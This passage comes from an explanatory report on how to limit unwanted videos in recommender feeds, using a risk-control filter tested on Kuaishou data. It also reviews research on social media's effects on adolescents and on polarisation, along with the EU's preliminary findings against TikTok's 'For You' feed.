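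$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The second term accounts for the next list, whose risk is still unknown. The *n* old lists have a total risk of *n*R̂. The formula sets the new list's risk to 1, the worst case, in which the user flags everything in it. The average over all *n* + 1 lists is then (*n*R̂ + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is the left side of the formula. If that average is at or below α, so is the expected risk of the new list, provided that the list comes from the same mix of users and videos as the old ones.

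Suppose the limit is 2%, so α = 0.02. With 999 lists, the rule becomes 0.999R̂ + 0.001 ≤ 0.02, so R̂ can be at most about 0.019, and the allowance for the unknown list barely tightens the limit. With 49 lists, that allowance is 1/50, which uses up the whole 2%, so R̂ must be zero. With fewer than 49, no threshold passes, even if nobody flagged anything. In general, the rule can't guarantee a limit below 1/(*n* + 1).

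A 2% limit on unwanted content makes the arithmetic easy but would have little effect on Kuaishou, where about 96% of the users studied flagged less than 1% of what they saw. Most of their feeds would meet the limit without a filter. A 0.05% limit would be more useful to them, but the rule needs at least 1,999 lists to certify it.

### Replacing videos instead of removing them

If the filter and the ranking use the same score, removing videos is a crude way to control the list. The filter removes the lowest-scoring videos first, but these would not have made the top 20 anyway. The list changes only once λ passes the score of the 20th video, and then it gets shorter as λ rises.

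De Toni and colleagues illustrate the problem with four videos. The user doesn't want video D, which has a score of 5, while A, B and C each have a score of 1. Any threshold high enough to remove D also removes the other three, so the user gets an empty list.

The argument for the guarantee requires that risk never rise as λ rises, but in the same example it rises from 1/4 with all four videos in the list to 1 once A, B and C are removed. De Toni and colleagues argue that removing videos cannot increase the risk, but that is true only of the number of unwanted videos, not their share. They mention a standard repair, which assigns each λ the highest risk found at any higher threshold and makes the filter more cautious.

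To make up for the shrinking list, they fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged. People do rewatch videos, and Kuaishou users spent longer on average with a video the second time. The system adds these old videos to the ones that passed the filter, ranks them all together and shows the top 20.

An unflagged video isn't always safe, though. In about 0.1% of repeat viewings, users flagged a video they hadn't flagged the first time. In at least three quarters of those cases, they had initially skipped the video without watching any of it. The researchers therefore also required that a user had watched more than a certain share of a video before it could be used as a replacement.

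### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on Kuaishou data from 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, using lists of 20 videos. They tried four scoring models and repeated the experiments ten times. When they filtered replacements by watch time, the share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the chosen limit for every model. Without the filter, the share exceeded the limit because users flagged some of the replacements. Requiring that the user had watched any part of a replacement video was enough to fix this. Stricter conditions, such as having watched at least half the video, left fewer replacements and made the lists shorter again.

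Ranking quality fell less with replacement than with removal, as measured by nDCG, which gives a list more credit for putting the videos a user values most near the top. Recall, the share of relevant videos that appear in the list, fell with both methods because a filter inevitably loses some new videos that the user would have liked. ECAT's announcement of the award overstated the results when it described the method as reducing unwanted content "without compromising accuracy".

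The researchers were surprised that the two models that learned from flags as well as from positive reactions needed to replace more videos than the two that ignored flags. The likely reason is that flags were too rare to learn much from.

All of this relies on recorded behaviour from one app. No user has tried the filtered feed, so nobody knows whether people would find it better or just repetitive. De Toni and colleagues know of no other public dataset with the kind of feedback they need. They hope Article 40 will give researchers access to data from other platforms, but researchers have had little success using it so far.

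The guarantee also applies only to the average across users. If nine users in ten get no unwanted videos and the tenth gets four in every list of 20, the average is 2%. This meets a 2% limit, even though unwanted videos make up 20% of the tenth user's recommendations. The calculation does not account for position, so an unwanted video counts the same at the top of the list as at the bottom.

A single threshold for everyone causes a different problem. People who flag a lot push it up, so those who rarely flag lose more videos than necessary. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a personal threshold for anyone with enough data, but few people would have enough. The median user's 4,623 videos make 231 lists of 20, and the tightest limit the method can certify with 231 lists is 1/232, or about 0.43%. About 85% of users were already below that limit, flagging less than 0.3% of what they saw.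 Collecting data for longer would help, but the method assumes that a person's dislikes stay the same in the meantime.

Replacement could also narrow what people see by showing them the same videos repeatedly. De Toni and colleagues suggest drawing on other sources, such as videos the user has saved for later or community-made lists.

People may flag a harmless video because it bores them and never flag one that harms them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. A user who watches videos like those in the TikTok case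 to the end and never flags one would have a measured risk of zero, and the replacement rule would treat those videos as safe to show again.

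## What the research says about effects on people and public debate

The TikTok case depends on the claims that the feed supplies more of whatever a user watches and that a long run of videos about sadness or body image can harm that user. Auditors can check the first claim with test accounts, but the second requires evidence about people, and most of that evidence concerns social media in general rather than ranking.

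### Adolescents' mental health

In *Social Media Use and adolescents' mental health and well-being* (2024), JRC researchers Sala, Porcaro and Gómez reviewed existing reviews of research on 10- to 19-year-olds. They screened 1,470 publications and read 61 in full. They excluded 18 that did not meet their criteria and 19 that they rated low in quality, leaving 24 reviews that covered 578 separate studies. They sorted the factors that influence the outcome of social media use into three groups: the adolescent's characteristics, how the adolescent uses social media, and the platform's content and design.

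The correlation between time on social media and depressive symptoms is stronger for girls than for boys. Some studies found that 10- to 15-year-olds, especially heavy users, were more vulnerable than older adolescents. Good offline friendships and the ability to manage emotions seem to offer some protection.

Findings conflict on how time spent on social media relates to mental health. Some studies link up to about two hours a day with better well-being, and many link longer use with low self-esteem, poor sleep and distress. A meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues estimated a 13% higher risk of depression for each extra hour of use, while a review by Keles and colleagues found no relationship between time and depressive symptoms. Passive scrolling tends to be associated with worse moods than posting or messaging, but some studies link both to depression. Two meta-analyses found a small positive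 correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms. The studies they combined differed widely, which suggests the link holds for some adolescents and not for others.

Sala and colleagues note that the platform's own role got the least attention in the 24 reviews, which dealt with platform design only tangentially, mostly through the effects of "like" counts. The reviews cover content in more depth, but they rarely separate content adolescents looked for from content a feed showed them. For example, some research found that more than half of adolescents who self-harmed had looked for self-injury material online beforehand. That finding is worrying, but it is about searches rather than algorithmic recommendations.

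Most of the underlying studies are cross-sectional. They measure social media use and mental health at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first. Depressed or lonely teenagers may turn to social media more, and almost half the studies in one review of loneliness treated loneliness as a cause of heavier use. Most studies also rely on people's own estimates of their hours on social media. Researchers still study Facebook more than any other platform, although adolescents have largely moved to others.

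Researchers could learn little about the effects of ranking even from perfect records of how long people use an app. Suppose two 14-year-olds each spend three hours a day on an app. One chats with friends, and the other watches the sad videos that the app keeps recommending. A study that measures only hours treats them alike, so it can't detect any effect of the recommendations.

Orben and colleagues found that heavier social media use at certain ages, 11 to 13 and 19 for girls and 14 to 15 and 19 for boys, predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. In a JRC brief that is not ECAT's work, Bertoni, Centeno and Cachia (2025) found that excessive use was associated with depression and anxiety in a representative sample of over 40,000 adolescents in four EU countries. Both studies measured use, not the effects of ranking. The evidence therefore supports a modest association between heavy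 use and poor mental health, but doesn't show how much of it, if any, comes from recommender systems.

An experiment that changed only the ranking could settle this, but Sala and colleagues complain that platforms don't disclose the results of their own tests. They also note that most of the advice in the 24 reviews is for adolescents, families and teachers. They want platforms to take more of the responsibility, for example by changing features that keep people watching, such as autoplay and infinite scrolling.

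### ECAT's work on young people

In *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency roundtables*, Manolios, Sala and colleagues summarise ECAT's discussions with specialists on mental and physical health, covering topics from self-harm and eating disorders to eyesight and sleep. The recommendations are based on expert judgement rather than measured effects, and include real content moderation, robust age checks and closer cooperation between platforms and researchers.

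For its November 2025 workshop on minors, ECAT chose 14 of 52 submitted abstracts, on subjects such as sleep, content moderation and methods for following young people over time. *Major platforms, minor users* (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2026) reports that many of the experts there called for more research and greater access to data. Students from a school in Seville also presented a survey of their classmates. The students named cyberbullying and addiction as the most common problems and proposed removing any profit that platforms make from addictive features (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *ECAT Research Workshop 2025*, 2025).

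In 2026, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency announced publications to help platforms identify risks and ways to mitigate them, along with work on what social media offers young people. A JRC brief published in August appears to be the work on young people. In it, Manolios, Chaudron and colleagues (2026) argue that public debate has focused on risks and has neglected benefits such as access to information and health tools, civic participation, play, self-expression and easier communication for children with disabilities. They link these benefits to rights in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

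The benefits of social media make its risks harder to mitigate, because Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when they act on a risk. Sala and colleagues found that social media can spread content promoting eating disorders, but that people recovering from eating disorders also use it to support each other and avoid relapse. A platform that demoted every video about eating disorders would reduce this support along with the harmful content.

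Similar doubts apply to keeping children off social media or smartphones altogether. Belgium's Superior Health Council attributes the decline in young people's mental health to several causes, including academic pressure, poverty and inequality, with digital media as a possible contributor (news.belgium, 2025). Most of its experts opposed a general smartphone ban for children under 13, citing insufficient evidence and practical difficulties.

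Two smaller projects from the 2025 RecSys conference concern recommender systems more directly. In one, *Inside the Frame*, Erasmo Purificato of the JRC presented a plan to link the audio-visual features of YouTube videos with children's engagement, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The project has no results yet. A study of this kind could test whether children watch videos for longer when they have faster cuts or louder sound. If they do, a system that ranks by watch time would tend to favour such videos, even if nobody designed it to. The study would still need a separate measure of harm, since children also watch good videos to the end.

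Purificato also presented a poster, *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?*, which tested diffusion recommenders for fairness. In training, these models add random noise to records of what users liked and learn to remove it step by step. They can then predict what else a user would like from an incomplete history. If the records contain many more examples from one group, the model may learn that group's tastes better and give everyone else worse recommendations. This matters for the duty to assess discrimination under Article 34, but unfair recommendations are a different problem from recommendations that damage someone's health.

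### Polarisation and *Fractured Reality*

Research on politics has an advantage over research on mental health because some experiments have changed the ranking itself. Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) review much of this research in *Fractured Reality*, a JRC report that is not an ECAT publication. They argue that platforms rank posts for engagement because they earn money from advertising, and that this favours negative, emotional or conflict-filled posts because people pay most attention to them. In their account, users end up in hostile camps that no longer agree on basic facts.

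The twelve authors used their expert judgment to choose and weigh the evidence, without a systematic search. They also adopt a standard called "minimum viable evidence", under which governments should start testing remedies before research has firmly established a harm. This is a sensible way to decide what to try, since waiting can also do harm, but it means the report may recommend a remedy without strong proof of the harm it addresses.

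The strongest evidence comes from X. In one field experiment, researchers moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents lower in people's feeds. These people became less hostile to the other side and felt fewer negative emotions than users who kept the standard feed. The drop in hostility was about as large as the rise in the United States over three years. The experiment compared the changed feed only with X's usual ranking, so it doesn't show whether that ranking creates more hostility than a chronological feed would.

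Another experiment found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content, demoted posts by traditional media and shifted users' political opinions to the right. This is the most direct evidence in the report that ranking can change what people think. The direction is similar to what Huszár and colleagues measured in 2020, although X has since changed owners and revised its ranking. Traditional media may be less visible partly because of how often news outlets post.

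The main evidence on the other side comes from Facebook. During the 2020 US election, researchers gave some users a chronological feed, and these users did not become less polarised than those who kept the ranked one. Scharfbillig and colleagues raise two objections. First, Meta had temporarily changed the ranked feed used for comparison, as Pierri and colleagues also point out. Second, in the experiment on X users' opinions, turning the algorithm off did not undo the shift it had caused. People may have kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced, a carry-over effect that Lum and Lazovich describe.

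Both objections are fair, but they only explain why Facebook's ranking might have polarised people despite the result, and are not evidence that it did. The findings from X may not apply to Facebook, because the platforms rank posts differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe Meta's systems as relying heavily on ties between users, and X's as favouring viral posts and confrontation. *Fractured reality* (2026), the Joint Research Centre's announcement of the report, is subtitled "how algorithms fuel polarisation and affect democracy", which fits the experiments on X better than the evidence on platforms in general.

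Users' own choices also separate them from one another. A study of about 208 million Facebook users found that the political news in people's feeds was already highly segregated, and that the news they liked or commented on was even more segregated. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute roughly a third of the segregation to the algorithm and two thirds to users' preference for content they agree with. These shares can only be approximate because users' choices and the algorithm influence each other.

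People on social media see opposing views as well as their own. Several studies found that platforms can expose users to more diverse content than they would otherwise get, though often in a hostile form. In some experiments, making people see opposing views increased polarisation, so a platform that simply added more posts from the other side could make it worse.

### Misinformation and trust

The report's claims about trust have less to do with ranking. In a German study that questioned the same people repeatedly, belief in disinformation predicted a loss of trust in traditional media and a move towards populist parties. Other research found that low trust predicted more exposure to misinformation. Distrust and misinformation may reinforce each other, but people who are already disaffected might believe false stories and lose trust whatever their feeds contain.

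A study of hate crimes against refugees in Germany offers stronger evidence of causation. Recorded hate crimes fell when internet outages cut people off from social media, and therefore from far-right incitement there. An outage is close to a natural experiment because it doesn't depend on local attitudes to refugees. But it cuts off private groups and messages along with the ranked feed, so the study can't isolate the effect of ranking.

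Estimates of how much misinformation people see depend heavily on the measure. Between 2017 and 2021, untrustworthy sites received less than 1% of visits to news websites in Germany and the UK, and about 4% in France and the United States. But on Facebook, such sites accounted for 19% of engagement in the United States and 23% in France. Ranking may explain part of this gap, but a small group of enthusiasts can also produce many of the likes, comments and shares that count as engagement. In one study, the fifth of users who read the most conservative news accounted for 62% of the exposure to fake news sources on Facebook.

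Scharfbillig and colleagues also acknowledge that misleading political claims change what people believe about the facts but have limited and inconsistent effects on their broader political attitudes. Political advertising aimed at narrow groups has a limited but replicated effect. They found little evidence that generative AI had transformed recent elections.

### Proposals for changing the feed

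Some of the proposals have been tested more than others. The experiment on X supports ranking antidemocratic posts lower. In a search engine experiment across ten countries, ranking unreliable websites lower cut engagement with misinformation by more than half. Both measures require someone to decide which posts are antidemocratic or which websites are unreliable. The report suggests that citizens' assemblies could oversee website ratings, which platforms would then use in their ranking.

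Another proposal would let users choose who ranks their feed. Under an "in situ data right", a user could keep an Instagram account but have another company's algorithm sort the posts, using the data where Meta already stores it. This would go well beyond Article 38, which guarantees only one alternative without profiling. Competition between companies could also improve the alternatives. But if people mostly prefer content they agree with, some may choose an algorithm that separates them further.

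Changing one person's feed also does little for users who feel trapped on social media. When researchers asked people what it would take to give it up, they wanted to be paid to leave alone but were willing to pay if their friends left too. Scharfbillig and colleagues take this as a sign that many users feel trapped and would be happier if everyone stopped. This is partly why the report also proposes a progressive tax on digital advertising to make engagement less profitable. It also calls for European platforms and infrastructure, and for a large shared research centre, a "CERN for Data and Democracy". These proposals are expert judgement about what might work, and nobody has tried them at the proposed scale.

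### The findings against TikTok

In its case against TikTok, the European Commission alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends, and that the resulting "rabbit holes" can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Its preliminary findings of November 2026 cover both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures to mitigate it, which Articles 34 and 35 require.

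The alleged mechanism is plausible. Scharfbillig and colleagues say TikTok's main feed relies on each user's behaviour, such as watch time and likes, and largely ignores whom the user knows. It is much less certain whether the resulting feed harms teenagers.

The Commission may not need to prove that a platform's feed harmed individual users. Article 34 covers foreseeable as well as actual harm, so a platform can break the rules by failing to examine a risk properly. The association between social media use and depression, together with the evidence on self-harm and body image, gives TikTok good reason to investigate, and it is better placed to do so than any outside researcher.

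The findings are preliminary, and TikTok has the right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission's short announcement does not mention ECAT. Scharfbillig and colleagues note that ECAT is working on audits of platforms' algorithms and that cases against X, TikTok and Facebook are under way, but do not link ECAT to the findings on rabbit holes.

Scharfbillig and colleagues cite the Jutland Declaration, in which 27 European governments called for better enforcement and stronger protection of young people online. The researchers argue that the EU should enforce its existing laws while it tests further measures, because conclusive evidence may come too late.
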